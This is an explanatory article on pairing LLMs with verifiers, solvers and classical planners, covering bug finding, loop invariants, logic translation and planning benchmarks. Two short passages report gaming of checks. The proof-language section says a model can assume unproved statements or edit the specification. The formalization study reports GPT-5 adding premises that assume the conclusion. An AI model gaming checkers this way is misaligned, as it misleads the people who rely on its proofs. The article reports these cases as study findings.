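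Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur found 59 bugs in programs from the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude Code found 44 with the same model, and Atlantis found 36. Code-Augur and Claude Code found similar numbers of known bugs, 33 and 32, but Code-Augur found 26 new bugs and Claude Code found 12. Broken assertions led to 21 of Code-Augur's 59 bugs and ordinary fuzzing led to 9, while the agent found the other 29 by reading the code. Averaged over this test and a second one, an audit cost $45 with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code, so a fairer comparison would have given Claude Code nearly three runs for each Code-Augur run.

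Strong models can find serious flaws without such a system, but they also raise many false alarms. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) cites a case in which a leading model, with no supporting program, found a previously unknown flaw in an operating-system kernel at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. Reading code is a good way to identify possible flaws, but the most efficient way to discard the false ones is still to run the code.

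### Proving a loop correct

None of these methods can show that a program has no faults left. That takes a proof, and loops are a major obstacle because a loop may run any number of times. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, use an example in the language C that amounts to this:

```
x starts at 1; y starts as any integer
while x is at most 10: set y to 10 - x, then add 1 to x
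at the end, check that y is below 10
```

The assertion in the last line is that y always ends up below 10. To prove it for every starting value, a verifier needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round, that every round keeps true, and that implies the assertion when combined with the fact that the loop has ended.

The statement "y < 10" fails immediately, because y might start at 50. But "x = 1 or x + y = 11" works. It is true at the start because x is 1. After any round, y is 10 minus the old x, and the new x is the old x plus 1, so x and y add up to 11. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y is at most 0, which is below 10.

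No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but checking a proposed one is often easy. The task therefore suits an LLM that proposes invariants and a verifier that checks them. Pirzada and colleagues used the verifier ESBMC, which turns the three conditions into formulas and passes them to a solver. Their system first tries simple comparisons between variables and constants, such as x ≥ 1, and keeps those that ESBMC can prove. If these aren't enough, it gives them to an LLM and asks for an invariant.

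The system can also use the correct part of a wrong answer. For example, if the LLM proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11", ESBMC rejects it because y need not start at 0. The system then checks the two halves separately, keeps the second, and completes the proof.

The researchers tried five open-weight models on 520 problems. They excluded 21 in which a number unavoidably grows too large for the computer to store, which left 499. The table shows how many each model solved.

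| Model | LLM and ESBMC only | With simple comparisons and splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 |

The two weakest models gained most. The strongest gained three problems, which means little, especially as 431 is the best of three runs. ESBMC checked the answers in both columns, so the table measures only the effect of the extra symbolic steps, not the value of having a verifier. Those steps also solved 75 problems without calling an LLM. Giving the models ESBMC's detailed counterexamples didn't help and often made the smaller models worse.

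The loop accepts only valid proofs, but it may never find one. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (Bembenek, 2025) points out that a conventional solver makes progress by ruling out each failed guess, whereas an LLM can keep proposing guesses that the feedback has already excluded. Bembenek suggests giving the search to a symbolic program that will eventually try every possibility, and using the LLM only to decide what to try first.

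### Code that comes with a proof

Some programming languages let programmers write a program and its proof together. In Dafny, a programmer can specify what must be true of a function's inputs and what will then be true of its result. The programmer adds loop invariants where needed, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets this specification. Verus does the same for Rust programs. The proof assistant Lean can also check programs, but the programmer often has to write out more of the proof.

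An LLM working in these languages has to write both the code and enough of the proof to satisfy the checker. This is harder than writing code that passes tests, but a wrong program can't get through by handling only the tested inputs. All three languages have ways to assume a statement without proving it, so the harness has to block these and stop the model from editing the specification. Otherwise, the model can cheat the checker as easily as it could delete a failing test.

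Even a valid proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for sorting but much harder to notice for a payroll system or a web browser. If the LLM writes both the code and the specification, it can repeat the same misreading of the task in both, just as it can in its own tests, and the proof will still succeed.

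A proof also depends on how the verifier represents the computer. For each language model they tested, Pirzada and colleagues count as solved between 9 and 14 problems that ESBMC could prove only by treating integers as unlimited in size. Integers in a real C program are limited in size, so these proofs don't rule out failures caused by a number getting too large.

The gpsd assertion was also wrong. Over four months, the developers added checks in one driver after another to keep the number of satellites within 184. They then found that one make of receiver can legitimately report up to 230, and enlarged the list. A proof that the number never exceeded 184 would have ruled out this fault, but the program still could not have handled all the satellites that receiver could report.

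## Translating a question into code or logic and letting a solver answer it

A verifier can work only on a problem stated in formal terms. Most questions reach an agent in ordinary English, so a system that uses a solver has to translate them first. The LLM turns the question into a program or logical formulas, and a Python interpreter or a solver computes the answer. Systems for planning and theorem proving divide the work the same way, using their own formal languages.

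### One question, two translations

Take the question "Every manager who travels files a report. Ana is a manager and filed none. Did she travel?" An LLM could translate it into first-order logic, a formal language that can make statements about every object of some kind:

```
for every x: if Manager(x) and Travels(x), then Files(x)
Manager(Ana)
not Files(Ana)
question: Travels(Ana)
```

The solver assumes that Ana travelled and checks for a contradiction. Ana is a manager, so by the rule she must have filed a report, which contradicts the third line. The assumption is therefore false, and the solver answers "no".

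Now suppose the LLM reverses the rule and writes "if Manager(x) and Files(x), then Travels(x)", which means that every manager who files a report travels. Ana filed nothing, so the rule doesn't apply to her. The solver finds no contradiction whether it assumes she travelled or not, so it returns "unknown". That follows from the formulas, but it is the wrong answer to the question. If Ana had filed a report, the same mistake would have produced "yes" when the right answer was "unknown".

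A right answer doesn't show that the translation was right, either. Some solvers make a closed-world assumption, treating anything they can't derive as false. Such a solver would answer "no" to the original question under both translations, because neither lets it derive that Ana travelled. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that tests which check only final answers can miss wrong formulas.

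The model's choice of vocabulary also affects whether the solver can find an answer. If the model writes "Files" in the rule and "FiledReport" in the fact about Ana, the solver treats them as unrelated and again returns "unknown". Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam", which a model can translate with a single property, PassedSomeExam. This translation is accurate but useless if a later sentence depends on which exam a student passed.

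### From arithmetic programs to logic solvers

Two groups published the arithmetic version of this idea in November 2022. Program-aided language models (PAL), by Luyu Gao and colleagues, and program-of-thoughts prompting, by Wenhu Chen and colleagues, both have the model write a Python program instead of working out the answer in prose. With OpenAI's Codex model, PAL solved 72.0% of the GSM8K school arithmetic problems, compared with 65.6% for reasoning in prose. Chen and colleagues reported an average gain of about 12% over prose reasoning on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

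PAL gained far more on GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the same problems. Codex solved 61.2% of these with PAL and 23.1% in prose. In one of them, a program has 531,811 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The translation takes a few lines of Python, and the interpreter returns a total of 3,244,047.1. (The tenth of a download comes from swapping in a new number without checking that the story still made sense.)

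In 2023, systems including Logic-LM and LINC extended the method to logic. Logic-LM has the LLM translate a problem for one of several solvers, then sends any error messages back to the LLM so it can correct the translation. On five sets of logic problems, it improved GPT-3.5's results by an average of 39.2% over plain prompting and 18.4% over reasoning in prose. LINC translates each sentence into first-order logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each version and takes the most common answer. With GPT-4, it scored 26 percentage points higher than prose reasoning on ProofWriter, which uses sentences built from simple templates. The two methods scored about the same on FOLIO, which uses stories written by people.

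In the third system, SatLM, the model writes only the conditions that the answer must meet, and the solver finds the steps. A PAL program lists the steps of the calculation in order, so the model has to work out how to solve the problem itself. SatLM beat program-aided models by 23% on a difficult subset of GSM8K-style problems.

### When a solver still helps

LLMs have since become much better at reasoning in prose. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o. The model solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems in prose, more than with any code-based method. On GSM-Hard, code still helped, raising the score from 69.1% to as much as 78.0%.

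The largest differences were on logic problems, where using a solver helped on some and hurt on others. In a zebra puzzle, clues such as "the person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow" determine who lives in which house. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the hard puzzles in prose and 62.1% when it wrote constraints for a Python solver. The clues are easy to translate, but finding the arrangement takes a long search. On EntailmentBank, which asks whether science facts support a conclusion, prose scored 81.8% and the solver version 27.4%. These problems need little search, but they depend on everyday knowledge that the text leaves out, and the solver can't use a rule that the model didn't write down.

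In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested four reasoning models and one ordinary model, GPT-4o. The models wrote programs in answer set programming, a logic language that can express defaults such as "a bird flies unless it is known to be a penguin". A solver called Clingo ran each program, and the model then read the output and accepted or revised it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

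| Task | Five models, alone | Five models, with solver | Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra-style puzzles, largest standard size | 65.3 | 88.5 | 74.7 | 96.7 |
| Custom puzzles, up to 12 by 12 | 24.2 | 71.3 | 32.3 | 97.7 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 8.4 | 59.8 | 10.3 | 74.7 |
| Defaults: does it hold in every possible case? | 59.0 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
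| Defaults: does it hold in at least one case? | 52.9 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 93.8 |
| BoardgameQA, conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 96.3 |

With a planning task included, the average rose from 51.3% to 78.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 12-by-12 puzzles alone and all of them with the solver, using about 25,000 tokens either way.

Part of the average gain comes from letting the models revise their programs. Their first programs averaged only 54.6%, barely better than the models alone, and revision accounted for the rest of the gain. The models working alone had no comparable chance to retry. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's first programs scored 83.7%, against 62.9% without the solver, so most of the benefit for the strongest model doesn't depend on retries. o4-mini's first programs scored 36.6%, much worse than the 63.4% it scored without the solver.

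The formal language has to suit the problem. When Ishay and Lee replaced answer set programming with a more common kind of constraint language that has no built-in way to express defaults, the systems answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the questions about what holds in every case, which was correct for only a third of them. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) found that no single language was best for every model. Three DeepSeek models did best with no solver, although the largest, DeepSeek-R1, did better with first-order logic once it was allowed ten times as many tokens.

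All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones can probably solve more of the puzzles without a solver, but the puzzles can be made larger, so the advantage of using a solver will likely shift to harder problems before it disappears.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

Different problems may need different solver languages, and an LLM can choose among them. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann et al., EACL 2026), an LLM classifies each problem and sends it to one of four solvers. These handle if-then rules, first-order logic, puzzles with constraints, and conditions that mix logic with arithmetic. The LLM then translates the problem into that solver's language.

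On a mixture of five benchmarks, GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. Without a solver, it scored at most 75.1%, even when the prompt included the type of reasoning needed. With solvers assigned at random, the system scored 29.0%. GPT-4o did better alone on only one benchmark, FOLIO, where it scored 76.0% without a solver and 69.1% with one. This fits the earlier finding that solvers help less with naturally written text than with text generated from templates.

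The framework also improved DeepSeek-V3.1's results, but some of the model's baseline scores can't be a fair measure of its ability. Its baseline score on PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions was 7.8%, far below chance.

Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct solver 97.7% of the time, but most of its translations broke the solver's syntax rules. It scored 12.6% with the solvers, compared with 60.8% for its best method without them. Training it on 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations raised its score with the solvers to 50.1%, still lower than without them.

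A small model can avoid this problem if it doesn't have to translate. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The router reduces a question to a sequence of word types, such as number, operator or name, and a small automaton learned from examples uses the sequence to classify the question. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to ordinary programs that parse the text themselves, and sends only word problems to the LLM, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

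The test had 100 questions, 25 of each type. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent with the same solvers | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

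Routing accounts for only part of the 40-point gap between the router's best score and the tool-calling agent's. The gap halves when the router has only 30 tokens for word problems. The rest comes mainly from algebra and logic, where the agent often wrote malformed calls or didn't call the solver. The router beats program-of-thought by 26 points, and 21 of those come from logic, because Phi-4-mini couldn't translate the rules into working Python.

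The router's logic program was written for the sentence patterns of the benchmark that supplied the logic questions. Each question type came from a different source, and the types were so easy to tell apart that hand-written rules also classified every question correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the test is small and the categories well separated. The result is good evidence for keeping a weak model away from questions that a parser can read, but it provides little evidence about questions in free-form English or about stronger models. The router saved energy only in its less accurate setting. With 30 tokens it used about a third as much energy as program-of-thought, and with 512 it used one and a half times as much.

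### How often the translation is wrong

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured translation errors sentence by sentence for three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). On three benchmarks with simple sentences, between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations were equivalent to the reference formula. On a new set of long sentences, each with seven to ten properties or relations, 23.1% were equivalent.

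Of the 3,000 translations of long sentences, 692 were correct and 1,288 were malformed, so a solver would have rejected the malformed ones. The remaining 1,020 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, and a solver would have accepted them.

Stronger models make far fewer translation mistakes, but a problem usually has several sentences, and mistranslating one can make the answer wrong. If a model translates each sentence correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it translates all of a ten-sentence problem correctly only about 82% of the time.

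In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, with the models writing both the translation and a proof in Lean. When the models were free to choose the answer, 95–99% of their output compiled, but only 85–87% of the compiled answers were right on FOLIO and 70–72% on the other benchmark. Many of the errors were answers of "uncertain"; when the models answered true or false, they were right 94–98% of the time.

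Kim and colleagues suspected that models might distort a translation to make a proof work. They found little sign of this when a model wrote the translation and proof in one pass. When they locked the translation before asking for the proof, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 cases, and in more than half of these it assumed the conclusion. A program can catch such additions by comparing the proof with the translation. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to catch because they were in the original translation. In one, "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores, and the LLM judging the translations missed it.

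Some measured translation errors come from mistakes in the benchmarks. Brunello and colleagues report that FOLIO and another common dataset, MALLS, contain many wrong or ambiguous reference formulas. A sentence can also have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, possibly different ones, and the two readings have different formulas.

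### Catching a wrong translation

Solver errors are the easiest feedback to use because the solver already reports them. They work well for fixing syntax. In Ishay and Lee's puzzle tests, revision cut the number of final programs that didn't compile from 360 to 18, but the number that ran and gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127. A solver can also find contradictory premises, but it wouldn't detect the reversed rule about managers, because that rule doesn't contradict any other premise.

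The model also cannot be relied on to notice when a program is wrong. In that study, 5% of the programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as correct were wrong, as were 37% of those that DeepSeek-V3 accepted.

Another method is to translate the same sentence several times and have a solver test whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation is wrong or the sentence is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method to find hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices, which have no reference formula to compare with. The method can't catch a misreading that every translation shares.

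A system can also translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. It may then detect that "every manager who files a report travels" is a different claim. Some systems instead translate the new English sentence back into logic and compare the two formulas. The reversed rule easily passes that test, because translating a wrong formula faithfully into English and back produces the same wrong formula.

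Clark and Katz tested such methods on correct formulas and on copies with one planted mistake. Their own method, FOL-Proof, derives the possible readings of a sentence using a hand-built grammar of English, then uses a solver to check whether the LLM's formula matches one of them.

| Method | ProofWriter: right accepted | ProofWriter: wrong rejected | Long sentences: right accepted | Long sentences: wrong rejected |
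|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three LLM judges | 99.4% | 61.1% | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Logic to English and back to logic | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judges are small models, and a frontier model would probably do better. FOL-Proof also got its perfect scores on fairly regular sentences, and the researchers had to write a separate set of conventions for each benchmark. FOL-Proof can accept a reading that the grammar allows but people rarely intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P.

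Using FOL-Proof as a strict filter leaves many questions unanswered, because one sentence without an approved translation is enough to stop the solver. When Clark and Katz let a solver answer only if FOL-Proof had approved every sentence, all its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA and 70.2% of RuleTaker. Using the first translation that compiled gave right answers to 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions and wrong ones to about 13%. The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

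Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check of this kind to companies that want to test a chatbot's answers against their own policies. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the service as a practical use of LLM-based formalisation, in which a model turns a policy document into rules for a solver. AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". The 99% figure is a maximum for recognising correct answers, and a buyer also needs to know how many wrong answers the service approves. The proof covers only the steps after the translation, so it does not rule out translation errors.

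AWS's later documents treat translation as something customers have to manage. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that revises a policy's rules until they pass the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions so that fewer translations are ambiguous, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's application has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user what they meant.

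## Planning: LLMs, classical planners and the two together

A planner is a solver that finds actions that lead to a goal, such as getting a package to London. In classical planning, the simplest and most studied version, there is only one agent, it knows every relevant fact, and each action has only one possible outcome.

### A truck and a package

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and roads join Paris to London and Brussels. These facts make up the state. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. Driving from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris. It removes that fact and adds the fact that the truck is in London. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. The goal is for the package to be in London, and a plan is any sequence of actions that achieves the goal,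 such as loading the package, driving to London and unloading it.

Most planners read this information in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of facts and actions that exist. Another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular task, so the same trucking domain file can be reused for any number of deliveries.

Trying every state quickly becomes impossible. With 20 packages, ten trucks and 50 cities, each package can be in 60 places and each truck in 50, which gives more than 10⁵² states. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions are still needed. A simple one for trucking gives 3 for a package waiting in the wrong city, 2 for a package in a truck that has not reached the right city, 1 for a package in a truck that has, and 0 for a delivered package.

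Greedy best-first search keeps a list of the states it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest estimate and adds every state that one more action can produce. From the start, the truck can load the package (estimate 2), drive empty to London (3) or drive empty to Brussels (3). The search chooses loading, then driving to London (1), then unloading (0). With a bad heuristic, it might try driving to Brussels first, but it would still find a plan eventually. The search is complete when the number of states is finite, and sound because it applies only actions whose preconditions hold.

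Some heuristics work in any domain. The widely used FF heuristic solves an easier version of the task in which actions add facts but never remove them, so a truck that has driven from Paris to London still counts as being in Paris.

If the plan has to be as short as possible, the planner can use A*, which adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimate. A* finds a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates. The trucking heuristic meets this condition for one package but not for two. If both have to go from Paris to London, it gives 3 + 3 = 6, but five actions are enough because the truck can carry both packages in one drive.

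### The case against LLM planners in 2024

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that LLMs can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. Their benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 problems from Blocksworld, a domain in which an arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of these without an example in the prompt. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved none, although the problems were otherwise the same and the change would not have affected a classical planner. They concluded that LLMs were retrieving plausible plans rather than working them out.

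They also thought that using an LLM only to translate questions for a solver wasted the knowledge it contains about how people get things done. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the LLM proposes a plan and a set of checkers, called critics, examines it, in a loop. For a PDDL task, the main critic is VAL, a program that simulates the plan and checks every precondition. If a plan starts by driving to London and then loads the package, VAL rejects the second step because the package is still in Paris. Other critics might check a budget or judge style, and an LLM may serve as the style critic. A controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, which can range from "try again" to a list of every error. Only the critics responsible for correctness have to accept the plan.

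With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the disguised Blocksworld problems, because it rarely proposed anything close to a working plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues conceded that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run when one can be used. Their loop is more useful when nobody has a complete formal model but individual requirements are easy to check. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on such tasks with ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9% on travel itineraries and from 3.4% to 40% on trips through several cities. Even with the loop, it solved only 6 of the 200 ten-city trips, which were the hardest. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading programs, which are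 rarely available for real trips, although GPT-4-Turbo could write equivalent critics that needed only small corrections.

### What o1 changed

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview weakened the argument a few months later. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. The researchers, who included Kambhampati, now called the model an approximate reasoner. But the classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in about 0.12 seconds, while o1-preview averaged 40 to 111 seconds, depending on the version of the problems.

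The model also recognised only 27 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable, and for 54 it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. A complete search can prove that a problem has no solution by examining every reachable state, provided there are few enough.

Valmeekam and colleagues then put o1-preview in the LLM-Modulo loop with harder problems.

| Task | o1-preview alone | In the loop | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
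|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of at least 20 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, pushing boxes around a grid | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Colouring graphs with 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |

The loop allowed up to ten tries, so some of each gain would have come from retrying alone. For Blocksworld, though, the critic's messages must have helped. The result took seven rounds, and seven independent tries with an average success rate of 23.6% would solve at most 85% of the problems.

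Looping with a checker could also make a cheap model competitive. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the problems for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini with a checker and up to 50 rounds solved 97% for $2.48.

### Frontier models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the comparison on much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first posted results in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some need more than 1,000 steps.

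Each LLM received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 45 in each domain, that the best planner and two of the LLMs solved. For the columns marked "random", the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

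| Domain | Scorpion Maidu (planner) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
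| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, and other planners did better in some domains. Someone who ran all three planners tested and kept the best result in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

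The planners still do clearly better than the LLMs in Miconic and Rovers. Both domains include tasks for which a planner's solution has well over 1,000 steps, and an LLM has to write every step correctly. Length can't fully explain the gap, though, because Gemini beat the planners in Blocksworld, where solutions can be just as long, and GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

The LLMs' advantage in Spanner probably reflects a weakness in common heuristics. In this domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut at the far end. The FF heuristic uses a simplified version of the task in which nothing is used up, so a single spanner can tighten all the nuts. Picking up a second spanner therefore doesn't improve the heuristic's estimate, and by the time the worker needs it, they can't go back for it.

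### How much of the 2024 position survives

These results refute the claim that LLMs can't plan. Retrieving memorised plans is also a poor explanation for Gemini's results, because the tasks were new and it solved only 14 fewer with random names. In its written reasoning, it often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure despite the random names, so experience with similar tasks may have helped there. It never identified the other four domains, but still solved 134 of their tasks, compared with 141 under the original names. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks overall with random names, so some models still depend heavily on familiar words.

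The argument for an outside checker still holds. VAL separated the 245 tasks Gemini solved from the 115 it failed. When a classical planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, so the user knows it failed, but an LLM can return a wrong plan that looks just like a right one. Newer models are better at checking their own answers than GPT-4 was, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether the models in their study could find their own mistakes, or how many more tasks the models would solve if they were given the errors VAL found, as in LLM-Modulo.

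The planners also need less hardware. They run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. An LLM can't guarantee that its plan is the shortest. VAL can confirm that a plan works, but proving that no shorter one exists requires something like A* with a suitable heuristic.

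### Writing the heuristic once

A company that plans deliveries every day could use an LLM to solve each task, or use it once to write a program that helps a planner solve all of them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried the second approach in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. For each domain, they had an LLM write 25 heuristics in Python, tested them on small training tasks and kept the best. Greedy best-first search then used that heuristic on larger tasks. Any plan the search finds is valid because the search still checks every precondition, so a bad heuristic only wastes time.

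DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks in the planner Pyperplan, compared with 243 for FF. The best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward solved only 324, even though Fast Downward is written in C++ and Pyperplan is a teaching program written in Python, which is much slower. The best heuristics trained by machine learning for each domain solved 371, roughly the same as R1's. R1 cost about 77 cents per domain. The group's leaderboard now lists 450 solved tasks for heuristics written by GPT-5.

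The method also works without PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes tasks in the programming language Rust, including some that are hard to express in PDDL, and reports results that often match those of leading planners for numeric problems.

Generating 25 candidates and keeping the best gives the LLM no information about what went wrong. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, replaced this with a repair loop. They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, a much simpler search that always moves to a state with a lower estimate and stops if there isn't one. A checker follows the improving moves on each training task. If it reaches a state with no lower-estimate neighbour, it sends the LLM that state, its estimate and the estimates of all its neighbours.

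In one Blocksworld example, block 1 is on block 2 and block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The LLM's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave 4. Lifting either block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic subtracted 1 for the block in the arm but only then added 2 for its covered destination. Since every possible move raised the estimate, hill climbing stopped. The repaired heuristic counted from the start that the two blocks were in each other's way, so the estimate began at 6 and fell to 5 when the arm lifted a block.

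With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain instead of 25. Hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks. Greedy best-first search solved 573 with the best of 25 heuristics from the same model and 298 with the FF heuristic. Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, and all other failures were due to the five-minute time limit. The checker had examined only small training tasks, so these results are strong evidence, but not proof, that the heuristics generalise.

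When the researchers replaced the counterexamples with a report of which task had failed and how many states the search had examined, hill climbing solved only 412 tasks. In that version they also asked for heuristics suited to greedy best-first search, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the feedback.

### Writing a policy, or keeping the shortest plan

An LLM can also write a policy, a program that takes the current state and returns the next action. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) allowed only actions whose preconditions held, and substituted a random permitted action if the program returned any other. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid. The policies solved 563 of 900 tasks, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a standard classical planner.

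In six of the ten domains, the policies solved all 90 tasks, but they solved none in Floortile or Sokoban, where the LLMs had found no rule that works. Chen and colleagues used the training tasks to decide, for each domain, whether to run the policy alone or combine it with a search. This raised the total to 630. (Pereira and colleagues used a shorter time limit and a slower planner, so their 623 isn't comparable.) Some of the policies' plans were also very inefficient. In a few Transport tasks, their total action cost was up to 100 times that of LAMA's plans, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

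Generated programs can produce good plans. *GenePlan* (2026) used evolutionary search to improve programs that write plans, and scored them by comparing the cost of each plan with the lowest cost any method found. The programs averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for Fast Downward with 30 minutes per task. Removing meaningful names from the PDDL files severely impaired the LLM's ability to write working programs. Chen and colleagues found that removing names had a more mixed effect. Some heuristics improved, but policies got worse in two domains.

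None of these programs guarantees a shortest plan. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) keeps that guarantee by using the LLM's program only to choose which facts to keep in several simplified versions of the task. The planner then calculates the exact cost of solving each version. Leaving facts out never makes a task harder, so no single estimate of the original task's cost is too high.

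Adding the estimates could still give too high a total, as it did for the two packages. The planner avoids this by splitting the count for each action among the simplified tasks. If each package's task counts the drive to London as half an action, the estimates are 2.5 each and add up to 5, the true number of actions. A* therefore returns a shortest plan whatever facts the LLM's program selects, although a poor selection makes the search slow.

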